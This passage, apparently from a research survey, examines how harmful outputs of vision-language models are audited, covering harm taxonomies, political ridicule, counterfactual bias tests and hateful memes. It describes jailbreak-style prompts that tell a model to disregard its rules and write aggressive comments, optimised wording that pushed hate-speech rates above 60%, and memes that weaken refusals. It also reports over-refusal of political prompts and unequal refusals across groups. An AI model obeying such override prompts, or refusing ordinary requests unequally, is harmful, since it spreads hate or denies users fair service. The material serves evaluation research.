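With a fixed list, auditors can ask every model the same questions about each harm. The official AILuminate test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. The highest grade, "excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable replies, or fewer than 12 if each prompt gets one reply. MLCommons sets the lower grades by comparing the model with a reference system. A model gets "poor", for example, if it produces more than three times as many unacceptable replies as that system.

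With a fixed list, auditors can also report that a harm did not occur. If none of 1,000 replies to prompts about self-harm is unacceptable, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies). When auditors group flagged outputs and self-harm does not appear, they cannot calculate this limit because they do not know how many prompts gave the models an opportunity to encourage self-harm.

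Laws and platform rules name particular harms, so a list based on them is easier to use for compliance than themes found in outputs. The AIR 2024 taxonomy, built from government regulations and company policies, arranges 314 risks in four levels. A company can check its duties on privacy or defamation against such a list. A theme such as "cultural and social critique" would be of little help in that check.

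Outputs and prompts often don't fit neatly into one category. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, collected 119,561 prompts from eight datasets and had GPT-4o mini relabel them with 16 AIR categories, plus "benign" and "harmful – other". The new labels often differed from the original ones. For example, the model relabelled most of the discrimination or bias prompts as sexual content.

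Some of the disagreement comes from the labelling model. When the researchers checked 1,316 of the new labels by hand, about 96% were correct for sexual content, 75% for hate and only 39% for fundamental rights. But they found that many prompts in the rarer categories had no single correct label. They recommend detailed definitions and several labels per prompt. Two audits that both report a rate for "discrimination" may therefore have measured different things.

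### What discovered themes add

The main argument for deriving categories from outputs is that nobody has to foresee them. The five themes are weak evidence for this, because racism and explicit content were already on most of the lists, and politics and humour are not harms. The video study by Pang and colleagues is a better example. Its largest category, "distorted or weird", overlaps with "shocking" and "disturbing" but has no exact counterpart on the five lists.

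Grouping outputs may be more useful for showing what a known harm looks like. An auditor who saw only the label "hate" would not have known that some of the flagged replies concerned police misconduct. Bavalatti and colleagues looked for such detail within their fixed categories by asking GPT-4o for three to five tags per prompt. In the subcategory for adult content, "visual aesthetics" was a common tag, which suggests that many of these prompts are worded as requests for art. A filter that lets through anything with artistic vocabulary would miss them.

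GPT-4o sometimes refused to tag prompts about child harm, violence and extremism, so the researchers learned less about some of the worst material.

### Revising a list with found examples

Auditors can start with a fixed list and change it when they find something it does not cover. Xu and colleagues did this while training their filter. They trained the model, tested it on labelled images and gave the errors to GPT-4o. If an error involved content the policy did not define, GPT-4o revised the policy. The researchers then filtered the images with the revised definitions, retrained the model and repeated the process until the dataset stopped shrinking or the results stopped improving much.

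The process can find a gap in the policy only if the gap causes an error. If pictures that mock disabled people are labeled safe in the training data and the model also classifies them as safe, no error occurs, so GPT-4o never receives the pictures and the policy stays the same.

The model also gains influence over its own training data. Four VLMs, including the model being trained, vote on whether each image fits its category. In round e, the model's own vote has a weight of w√e, and each of the other three has a weight of (1 − w√e)/3. If w were 0.25, all four votes would count equally in the first round, but by the fourth, the model's own vote would count for half and each of the others for a sixth. Xu and colleagues increase the weight because they expect the model to improve, but this also gives more weight to any mistake it keeps making.

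*ShieldCLIP* also takes a hybrid approach to expanding the old list, but it drew its 578 concepts from a published collection rather than from the outputs of the models under test. The expansion could add categories that the old list lacked, but only for harms that the collection included.

A simpler method is to give annotators an "other" category and examine what they put there. In Bavalatti and colleagues' data, 6.56% of prompts (about 7,800) were labeled "harmful – other", more than enough to group into topics. People would have to check these labels first, because only about half were correct. In an audit of VLMs, annotators would need to see each reply with its image, and some of the replies would need to have low toxicity scores.

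Each revision of the list, like a change of scorer, makes new results harder to compare with old ones unless the auditor keeps the old outputs and sorts them again using the new list.

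## Ridicule of politicians and political hostility

The political theme has the most topics in the audit by Erol and colleagues, ranging from clumsy public appearances to accusations of sexual crimes. A newspaper or a court would treat these two very differently.

### What the political topics contain

Several topics are about competence and mental fitness. Their characteristic words include "bumbling" and "dementia" in topics with Joe Biden's name, and "dumbest" in one that includes the GOP and Tim Huelskamp, a former Republican congressman. Other topics are about dishonesty and crime. "Liar" appears in a topic that includes the name Mitt (presumably Romney), "conned" in one about Donald Trump, and "depraved" in one with Nancy Pelosi's name. The topic on criminal allegations includes "rumor" and "pardon" but no politician's name.

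Partisan insults target voters and ideas as well as politicians. One topic combines "supporter", "Trump", "arrogant" and "stupid", and another has "communist" and "Barack". Some topics suggest sarcastic praise, such as one containing "staged", "stunning" and "performance". GPT-4o's labels do not always match the tone of the words. The topic labelled "Political Satire and Criticism" includes "scumbag", which sounds more like an insult than satire.

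A reply can also be hostile about politics without naming a politician. Erol and colleagues showed LLaVA a meme that calls taxation theft, along with the prompt that tells a model to disregard its rules and add an aggressive comment. The reply scored 0.911 for toxicity. Because the prompt asked for aggression, the score is stronger evidence that the model follows such instructions than that it has a political leaning.

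Democratic politicians appear in nine of the 26 topics and Republican ones in six, excluding ambiguous names such as Johnson and Ron. This is weak evidence that the models were harsher on Democrats, because six of the nine topics name Biden, and two of those six have identical word lists. A name also doesn't show whom a reply attacks, since "Biden" can appear in an attack on him or on his critics.

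### Criticism, satire, insult and false allegation

The table applies three definitions of harm to four sentences that a model might write about the mayor and his half-built bridge. The first definition comes from HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19 from *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021). UnsafeBench covers images, so for its definition each sentence is the caption of a cartoon of the mayor.

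| Kind | Example | HarMeme | UnsafeBench | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "The mayor held the opening two years before anyone could cross." | Harmful | Political | Acceptable |
| Satire | "Mayor unveils the world's most expensive diving board." | Harmful | Political | Acceptable |
| Personal insult | "The mayor is a pompous fool." | Harmful | Political or harassment | Acceptable |
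| False allegation | "The builder paid the mayor to leave it unfinished." | Harmful | Political | Defamation |

An audit with 100 outputs of each kind could therefore report 400 harmful outputs under either of the first two definitions and 100 under the third.

A filter has good reasons to treat criticism, satire and insults differently. Voters need criticism to judge an official, and they can check whether it is true. Satire exaggerates so openly that nobody takes it literally, so blocking it removes an opinion rather than a falsehood. An insult makes no checkable claim. A school might block insults that a debating forum might allow, and a filter can follow either rule by looking at the wording.

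The false allegation that a builder paid the mayor could do him the most damage, yet it contains no rude words and would probably get a low toxicity score. Neither the sentence nor the picture shows whether the builder paid him, so a filter would need outside evidence or a person who can look for it.

This is even harder when a model explains memes, because its output may report an allegation ("The meme implies that the builder bribed the mayor") or make one ("The builder bribed the mayor"). BERTopic would probably put both sentences in the same topic because they are about the same alleged bribe.

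US law also separates false statements of fact from mockery. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation over official conduct has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court applied the same standard to a magazine's crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell. Falwell lost because readers could not reasonably have taken the parody as fact. These rulings limit lawsuits, but a company can still forbid satire that the law protects.

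### How HarMeme's guidelines affect the count

Pramanick and colleagues define a harmful meme as one that could harm a person, an organisation, a community or society. Their guidelines count mocking or ridiculing a person or an idea as a subtle form of attack. The claims behind a harmful meme may be "verified or unfounded", so a meme about a politician's bribe can count as harmful whether the bribe was proved in court or invented.

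The guidelines describe satire as the ironic exposure of vices or follies, usually to correct them, and list it as one form that harm can take. But the annotators also learned to distinguish harmful content from satire, and the two instructions seem hard to follow together.

In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to Harm-P, a dataset of 3,552 memes about US politics. Annotators labelled 258 memes very harmful, 1,487 partially harmful and 1,807 harmless. The two harmful categories together make up 49% of the memes, and the very harmful ones alone make up 7%. The researchers describe one partially harmful meme as arguably neither hateful nor offensive but somewhat harmful to Joe Biden during an election. HarMeme has a similar example about Donald Trump.

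Erol and colleagues also used 3,552 memes about US politics. These came from a later collection but are almost certainly the same memes. If so, about half of the political memes in their audit were harmless even under this broad definition.

The annotators, who were linguists and language-technology researchers, at first often disagreed about how to apply the definition. Their average kappa was 0.27 on a trial set of 100 political memes. It rose to 0.71 after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the memes, and was 0.68 for the full dataset. *DISARM* (2022) later relabelled Harm-P to separate the people and groups that a meme harms from those it merely mentions. A filter based on names would make many mistakes, because the same politician can be a target in one meme and a harmless reference in another.

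Language models often disagree with these labels unless they are given the rule behind them. In *Read as You See*, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) turned memes into text descriptions and asked language models to classify them. Without guidelines, Qwen2.5-14B agreed with HarMeme's labels on 59.6% of the test memes, less than the 65% it would have reached by calling every meme harmless. With guidelines, it agreed on 83.6%.

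Those guidelines instructed the model not to assume that a meme was humorous, and to treat satire or mockery that damages a politician's reputation as harmful. They also described typical attacks on particular people, such as taking Trump's statements out of context to embarrass him, or portraying Biden as childlike or forgetful. A joke about the pandemic that involved no politician or celebrity could be classified as harmless. The meme descriptions were the same with and without the guidelines, so the improvement came from telling the model what counts as harm in the dataset.

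On Harm-P, guidelines helped much less, raising agreement from 60.0% to 65.4%. Labeling every meme harmless would have given 51%. Classifiers trained on thousands of Harm-P's own labels exceed 90%, perhaps because they learned annotators' habits that are hard to put into a written rule. Pan and colleagues also found that models sometimes classified memes labeled harmful as mild ridicule that is normal in politics. They suggest that some of these labels may be inconsistent or wrong.

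The political category in *UnsafeBench* is broader in a different way, because its examples include campaign posters, slogans, flags and cartoons. Qu and colleagues labelled 316 of the 418 AI-generated images in this category unsafe (76%), but only 171 of the 413 real ones (41%). Political cartoons can count as unsafe in *UnsafeBench*, but HarMeme and Harm-P contain no cartoons because the researchers rejected them as too hard for AI systems to interpret.

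Different annotators might also have produced different counts. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes research in which the labels for political images varied with the annotators' party and gender. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025), a study of AI-generated images on 4chan's politics board, found that about 10% showed politicians in exaggerated or demeaning ways. Its example is a picture of Trump holding an assault rifle. Whether annotators see that picture as an accusation or a compliment might depend on their view of Trump.

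### OpenAI's rules on public figures

OpenAI has become more permissive since its 2022 DALL·E policy, on which UnsafeBench is based. According to the August 2025 version of OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, the image generator in GPT-4o can often depict a public figure from a text prompt. Users may not create images to impersonate, harass or intimidate the person shown, and they may not edit images of real people without explicit consent. Read literally, these rules let a user request a new caricature of a senator but not turn a press photograph of her into one without her consent.

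An October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* also restricts the use of a person's likeness or voice without consent. An auditor who still used the 2022 list would mark as unsafe many pictures that the later rules allow.

Public figures could reportedly opt out of having their likeness generated. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. An opt-out can protect people from abuse, but it could also let a politician escape caricature.

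Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2, its video app, after his daughter objected to demeaning ones. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should have the final say over how they are depicted. If OpenAI applied that principle to serving politicians, they could block videos that ridicule them.

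### Whether models treat parties and politicians equally

A model could also be unfair by mocking one party more readily than another. The clearest measurements of unequal treatment concern political text rather than memes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compared models on even-handedness, or treating opposing political requests alike, and on how often they refused.

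| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Refusals alone cannot explain the differences, because Gemini refused almost as often as Grok but was far more even-handed. The score does not show which side a model favours. Training for consistency raised another model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% and removed its refusals, so developers can apparently correct much of the imbalance without making a model avoid politics.

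*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) examined what chat models wrote about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, judges and journalists. On average, the models wrote more positively about figures left of centre than about those right of centre. Models without chat training leaned the same way, but much less.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these sentiment results. GPT-4o-mini rated the sentiment, and as a chat model it may have the same tilt as the models it rated. A difference in average sentiment may also be fair, because an accurate text about someone with a major scandal will be more negative than one about someone without. Finally, a model that writes warmly about a senator in a biography might still mock her when asked for a funny caption.

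*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that the image generator DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in simplified Chinese about China, 66% of those in traditional Chinese about Taiwan, 52% of those in Ukrainian about Ukraine and 50% of those in Russian about Russia. The rate for English-speaking countries was below 17%. Language and country changed together, so these figures don't separate the effects of the two. Special caution about authoritarian governments would not explain the pattern, because the rates for Taiwan and Ukraine were also high.

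The researchers tried each DALL·E 3 prompt up to 25 times and counted it as refused only if every attempt failed. A prompt that the system refused at random 90% of the time would have failed all 25 attempts only 7% of the time. The published rates therefore mostly reflect prompts that the system refused almost every time, and a user who tried each prompt once could have seen more refusals. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused less often, but it also refused some prompts about immigration and policing.

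*VISTA* (2026) audited VLMs with neutral questions about pictures, such as what the main arguments are on each side of an issue, and removed leading questions and loaded words from the prompts. The main pattern it lists for LLaVA-1.5 is the model's stance towards particular entities, and the main pattern for Phi-3.5-Vision is selective refusal. Neither finding compares political parties, but the neutral wording would suit a test that does.

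Such a test could use pairs of memes that differ only in the politician shown. Suppose a model captions 1,000 pairs, each showing a politician from party A in one meme and from party B in the other. It insults both politicians in 50 pairs, only A's in 40 and only B's in 20. The insult rates, 9% and 7%, differ by only two percentage points. But if the model treated the parties equally, the 60 pairs with a single insult should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about 1% of the time. The jokes would have to suit both politicians equally well. A joke about age, for example, would not be a fair test if one were 45 and the other 80.

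### Whether political ridicule belongs in a harm audit

There is a serious case for leaving ridicule of politicians out of harm audits. Politicians have power, and mockery is one way people without power hold them to account. An audit that counts mockery as harm makes a model that jokes about everyone look dangerous, and a developer who trains the model to score better may end up protecting whoever is in office. Although a party cannot feel hurt, Harm-P even includes parties and other organisations as targets, 536 times in all.

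This argument works well for criticism, satire and most mild insults, but not for false allegations or threats. A voter who wrongly believes that the mayor took a bribe may vote differently because of it, so the lie harms others besides the mayor. Threats can drive people out of politics whatever their views.

Coordinated abuse is harder to audit. A councillor has to accept one caption that calls her a fool, but 10,000 differently worded ones in a weekend may make her resign. A VLM could write them automatically, which is the kind of misuse that Erol and colleagues warn about. Each caption may be no worse than one an annoyed resident would write, so an audit that judges captions one at a time will either miss the campaign or flag the resident's caption too.

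Platforms can look for coordination among accounts, for example by counting how many post about the same person within an hour. Model auditors can take a narrower measurement by counting the different insults a model will write about one named person before it refuses.

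## Stereotypes and attacks on identity

A stereotype assigns a trait to someone because of a group they belong to, as in "Women are too soft to run a city." An identity attack expresses hostility towards people because of their group, as in "Keep women out of city hall." Political insults differ from both because they mostly target people for what they do or believe.

VLMs can produce stereotypes and attacks on identity unprompted or in response to hateful input. In the unprompted case, a user asks for a description of a photograph, and the answer depends on the person's apparent race, sex or body type. In the other case, a user supplies a hateful meme, and the model repeats or extends its stereotype. Erol and colleagues used only memes as inputs, so they could find mainly the second kind. Detecting unprompted stereotypes requires a different method, because a single reply seldom reveals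 one.

### Comparing images that differ only in the person

The counterfactual method is designed to isolate the effect of a person's apparent group on a model's answers. Auditors make a set of images that are alike except for the person's apparent group. They give the model each image with the same prompt, which mentions no group, and compare the answers. The images must otherwise match because if a model calls a man in a white coat a doctor and a woman in a white coat a nurse, the difference may come from their sex or from a stethoscope in one picture and a clipboard in the other. Auditors repeat the test many times because a model's answers also vary at random.

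Suppose auditors make two versions of a photograph of a mayor at a half-built bridge, one with a man and one with a woman, and collect 1,000 captions for each from a model. The captions mention the mayor's children 60 times for the woman and 10 times for the man. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. A single caption could not show that the model treats the two differently, since it might mention a father's children too.

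### A test with 57 million responses

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to about 171,000 generated images of people at work. The same surgeon might appear in 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two sexes. Other sets combined race or sex with five physical traits (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Five open models, most of them versions of LLaVA, produced over 57 million responses. GPT-4o produced a smaller sample of 78,000 responses for each prompt.

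To measure the gap within a set, the researchers scored each response with Perspective API and subtracted the lowest score from the highest:

MaxToxicity(c) = max t(c, g) − min t(c, g),

where t(c, g) is the score of the response to the image in set c that shows group g. If four versions of a surgeon get scores of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.41, the gap is 0.36. The average score is only 0.15, and no response reaches the common threshold of 0.5.

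The table gives the gaps for a prompt that asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics. A tenth of the gaps were larger than the figure in the "90th percentile" columns.

| Model | Race and sex, mean | Race and sex, 90th percentile | Physical traits and sex, mean | Physical traits and sex, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
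| InstructBLIP | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Even an unbiased model would have gaps above zero, because its responses vary at random and the formula uses only the highest and lowest scores. Larger image sets also tend to have larger gaps. The sets that combined physical traits with race had 30 images, while those that combined them with sex had 10, and the open models' mean gaps were 24% to 36% larger in the bigger sets. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the extra images alone would widen the gap by about a third.

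In the sets with the largest gaps, a Black man or woman received the highest score 40% to 50% of the time, although they appeared in only 2 of the 12 images. Obese people received it 60% to 80% of the time, although they appeared in only 2 of 10 images. Random variation would have spread the highest scores evenly across the images.

Perspective API, which scored the responses, may account for part of the racial difference. When the researchers compared it with three human annotators on 50 responses that described a person as Black, Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.88 for a general sample. One false alarm was a neutral description of a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster. With obese people, some high scores came from words such as "fat", which are tactless but describe the picture, whereas "lazy" describes nothing visible. When the prompt asked only for personality traits, the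 90th-percentile score for physical traits and sex was still 0.49 for BakLLaVA and 0.29 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

GPT-4o's smaller gaps are partly due to refusals. It declined to give keywords for 4% to 6% of the images of obese people, about five times its rate for the other groups in those sets. A user who asks about a photograph of an obese person is therefore more likely to get no answer, which is also unequal treatment.

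Howard and colleagues also looked for words that the models used more often for one group than for others. GPT-4o then selected the words that could reinforce a stereotype, and a manual check found about 82% of its selections correct. The selected words for Black men included "rapper", "basketball" and "jail", and those for Black women included "sassy" and "bossy". The models described young Asian people as "studious" and "reserved", which are stereotypes even though they sound like praise. LLaVA-1.5-7B sometimes gave "terrorist" as a keyword for a Middle Eastern person.

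Other differences involved no offensive words. The models used the fewest words related to competence for obese and old people. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote backstories about three times as long for white women as for Indian women. But when the models rated people's job performance as a number, they mostly treated the groups alike, except that they gave obese people lower ratings.

Some philosophers object to the counterfactual method because race and sex shape a person's whole life, so nobody can change one and leave everything else the same. Howard and colleagues accept this for people but argue that their test changes an image, where the background and clothing can stay the same. The image generator may still have introduced its own stereotypes. In a smaller test with 4,934 real photographs from an existing dataset, which were not matched in this way, most models again had the highest toxicity scores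 for Black people.

### Direct questions and free descriptions

In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) had already used the method on a smaller scale. Their dataset, PAIRS, contains 200 generated images of 50 scenes, each shown once with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They tested four early open models. When a question offered two possible occupations, all four models chose the typically male one significantly more often for men. The models tended to call a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse. Three of the four gave white people higher social status, but the difference was significant for only two.

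When the models were asked directly whether a person in an ambiguous scene was a criminal, their answers did not differ significantly by the person's race, but their free descriptions sometimes did. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words related to crime or prison to describe the Black man, and none used them for the white woman. One model wrote that she felt professional in her orange suit. This comparison uses only 18 texts per person from each model, and the researchers found clear racial bias in three of ten such scenes. Auditors still have reason to collect free descriptions as well as answers to direct questions.

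For a direct question, it is fairly clear that an unbiased model should either decline to guess or give the same answer for all four people. Fraser and Kiritchenko find stories harder to judge. A story that never mentions race may ignore discrimination that a real person would face, but a model that gives every Black character a deprived childhood repeats a stereotype.

### Tests of newer models

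In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and used an image model to edit only the faces, giving each photograph ten versions, one for each combination of five races and two sexes. Pose, clothing and background stayed almost unchanged.

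One task showed the models two versions of a photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more. In 79% of the pairings of groups, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. The models generally chose men as the higher earners, but chose women when asked whom they would rather approach for directions. These figures are weak evidence of the models' own bias, because the prompt asked them to estimate how society might judge people, even if that judgement was a stereotype. A model that can accurately reproduce stereotypes would appear very biased just by following this instruction.

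The salary task is more convincing because its prompt did not mention stereotypes. The model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on a short biography and a portrait. The researchers paired each biography with every version of the portraits for that occupation, so experience and education could not explain differences between groups. The recommended salaries still changed with the face, though the size and direction of the gap varied by model and occupation. The largest racial gaps were for chief executives. A few very high salaries can shift a mean without affecting the median, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that gaps exist.

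Chen and colleagues also found differences that an average can hide. Suppose a model guesses that everybody in group A has a master's degree, but that half of group B has a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. If the three levels count as 2, 3 and 4, both groups average 3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the whole distributions instead:

JSD(p_g, p) = ½ KL(p_g ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m), where m = ½(p_g + p).

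p_g is the distribution of answers for one group, and p is the distribution for all groups. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are the same. In the example, the groups are equal in size and have the same average, but the JSD is about 0.22 for each group.

All these tasks required a choice or a number, so they do not show how GPT-5 or Gemini would describe the same people in free text. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since.

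### Why an average toxicity rate hides the difference

A fair model and an unfair one can have the same overall toxicity rate. Suppose one model gives toxic descriptions of 5% of people in each of ten groups of equal size. Another does so for 2% of people in nine of the groups and 32% in the tenth. Its overall rate is also 5%, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

Separate toxicity rates for each group would reveal this, but they would not help if no reply is toxic. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short references for male doctors and 1,000 for female doctors. It calls 300 of the men "brilliant" and 100 "caring", and does the reverse for the women. Every reference is kind, and every toxicity score is close to zero. A hospital that used these references to choose a head of research could still favour men. The harm is in the difference between the groups, so auditors can find it only by comparing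 many replies.

Auditors need large samples to detect small differences between groups. If a model uses a demeaning word in 1% of replies about one group and 2% of replies about another, an auditor needs about 2,300 replies per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The occupation test in PAIRS has 120 answers per sex for each model. That is enough to detect a large difference between the sexes, but not a rare problem that could affect thousands of people on a popular service.

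### Reducing unprompted stereotypes

Howard and colleagues tried adding five instructions to the prompt, such as one against judging people by their appearance. In the characteristics test that varied physical traits and sex, the most effective instruction lowered the 90th percentile of the gap from 0.39 to 0.18 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same instruction barely helped BakLLaVA. All five instructions made the gap larger for LLaVA-Gemma, the smallest model, perhaps because it has trouble following several instructions at once.

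The underlying language model may be a better place to start. The researchers gave written descriptions of the people to the language models on which the VLMs were built. Each language model's toxicity gaps correlated with those of its VLM (r between 0.50 and 0.77), so much of the bias probably existed before the model could process images. Most of the VLMs had larger gaps than their language models, which suggests that training on images made the bias worse.

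Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, use the counterfactual idea to change the answer itself. They first train a simple classifier to recognise a person's apparent group from the model's internal representation of a photograph. The classifier provides a direction, d, along which the groups differ. For a new image, the method shifts the representation h away from the person's own group:

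h′ = h − α P σ d,

where P is the classifier's estimate of the group, σ is the typical spread of the representations and α sets the strength of the shift. The model then predicts the next word for both h and h′, and the method combines the predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. If the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.7 for the man in the picture and 0.3 for his female counterpart, equal weights would produce 0.5 for either person.

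On average, this method reduced gender bias about occupations by 61% on one benchmark and racial stereotypes by 48% on another, with little loss of general ability. The method needs access to the model's internal representations, so people who use a closed model through a developer's service cannot apply it themselves.

### Stereotypes supplied by a meme

A hateful meme usually contains the stereotype already. *From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used 39 such memes, most from well-known families such as an antisemitic caricature of a merchant and racist versions of Pepe the Frog. It first tested whether models understand them. Seven open models gave 12,775 responses to questions about what the memes show, refer to and express, and three experts rated the responses from 1 to 5 for how informative and accurate they were. When the prompt didn't include the meme's name, the models'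 average scores ranged from 3.09 to 3.87 for informativeness and from 3.68 to 4.07 for accuracy.

These ratings measure understanding, not harm. The models never refused to answer a question, and they sometimes described hateful memes as playful or satirical. None of the experts belonged to the groups the memes attack, so they may have underestimated how offensive some responses were.

The researchers then asked four of the seven models to write hate speech, jokes and slogans based on the memes. They counted a response as harmful if Perspective API scored it above 0.7. About 40% of the hate-speech responses exceeded this threshold for toxicity and about 20% for identity attack. For jokes and slogans, Ma and colleagues report a share of over 10% in their summary but approaching 10% in their detailed results.

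The 40% figure seems to describe the two models with 7 billion parameters, because the two with 13 billion hardly ever exceeded the threshold when asked for hate speech. If both smaller models reached 40% and the larger ones stayed near zero, the rate for all four would be about 20%. An automatic search for more effective wording raised the rate for the smaller LLaVA model to over 60%.

The larger models refused only 27% and 28% of the plainly worded requests for hate speech. Most of their responses neither began with the standard apology that the researchers counted as a refusal nor scored as toxic. Some of these warned about the request, which is a good outcome, but others may have expressed the same prejudice politely. No model refused to write a joke or a slogan, although these can express the same hatred in a form that people share more readily.

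Ma and colleagues did not repeat the requests without the memes, so their results do not show how much the images added. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, compared responses with and without memes for a wider range of harmful requests, including fake news and scam emails. The table gives the share of responses that a guard model classified as harmful. In the last column, the model had to describe the meme before it received the request.

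| Model | Request alone | With meme | After describing the meme |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31% | 75% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31% | 69% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 7% | 16% | 12% |

Adding the meme increased the share of harmful responses for all 14 models in the study. A likely explanation is that the models had learned to refuse harmful text but did so less reliably when an image came with it. The requests were based on the memes, so they might also have made less sense alone. This probably isn't the main reason, because LLaVA-1.5-7B completed 81% of the harmless requests without the meme and 57% with it.

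The results also suggest that the rates from Ma and colleagues may not apply to newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave far fewer harmful responses than the LLaVA models, but the 3-billion-parameter version from the same family did almost as badly as the LLaVA models. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer, especially if it is small enough to run on a home computer. The table combines all kinds of harm, so the rates for hate alone could differ.

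### What people and models consider harmful

Auditors often use a language model to judge which associations are harmful, as Howard and colleagues did with GPT-4o. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgements with those of people, but only for text models. It found 1,580 associations between personal characteristics in stories by 23 models, such as one between high income and being Jewish. The same 23 models and a panel of 247 people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 5, how far each association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

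People and models agreed moderately on how harmful the associations were, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean that they ranked the associations in the same order. On average, the models rated associations involving income, education, religion, age and immigration as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and those involving gender as more harmful, by 0.12 points. These differences are small, but they were similar across models from different developers, so using several models as judges would not remove them.

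If GPT-4o has the same tendency, the word lists from Howard and colleagues may omit some stereotypes about poverty and age. The manual check would not have revealed this because it tested only whether the selected words were stereotypes, not how many stereotypes GPT-4o had missed.

The panel is not a neutral standard either, because about 90% of its members were white and all lived in one country. They may have missed insults that people elsewhere would recognise. People can also disagree about whether a true association is harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that poor people have less schooling on average, but that a model that always gives poor characters little education still reinforces a prejudice about class.

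### The racism and cultural-critique themes

The racism and cultural-critique themes that Erol and colleagues found probably come largely from the hateful memes they used. In the topic on police misconduct, some replies may repeat a racist meme, while others may condemn racist policing in strong language. The topic on violence and feminism could include threats against women, attacks on a political movement or explanations of a meme containing such threats. Auditors would have to read each reply alongside its meme to tell these cases apart.

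Unprompted stereotypes are probably missing from both themes, because the researchers grouped only replies with high toxicity or insult scores. To find them, auditors could collect backstories for matched portraits, sort them all by topic regardless of score, and compare how often each topic occurs for each group of people. For example, if 12% of the backstories for Black characters and 3% of those for white characters were about overcoming a deprived childhood, the auditors would have found a stereotype even if every story was sympathetic.

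## Humour as a carrier of harmful content

A joke can pass on a stereotype without stating it because, as Elson notes in *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (2025), humour often arises from the unsaid. A meme might show a woman smiling beside a badly dented car, with the words "Parking went well today." The text contains no insult, but readers who know the stereotype that women drive badly will supply it. If a second picture shows her husband climbing out of the driver's seat, the same words mock the people who assumed it was her fault, so an auditor who has only the words cannot tell the two jokes apart.

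A joke's meaning can also depend on who tells it to whom. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five text models identical jokes and varied only the identities of the speaker and the listener. Even when the jokes mentioned no group, the models attributed malice to an able-bodied speaker addressing a physically disabled listener 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% when the roles were reversed.

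Some difference is defensible, because a joke can hurt more when it comes from someone with more power. The results for jokes about Chinese people are harder to defend, because neither the speaker nor the listener was the target. The models judged these jokes malicious 73.1% of the time when a white speaker told them to a Black listener, but 44.3% of the time when the roles were reversed. The models could have answered "uncertain" but rarely did.

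The identities of the speaker and the target also affected whether models would write a joke. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's jokes about poor people than for the reverse, while Grok 4's gap was 3.8 points. Auditors who never specify the speaker will miss such differences.

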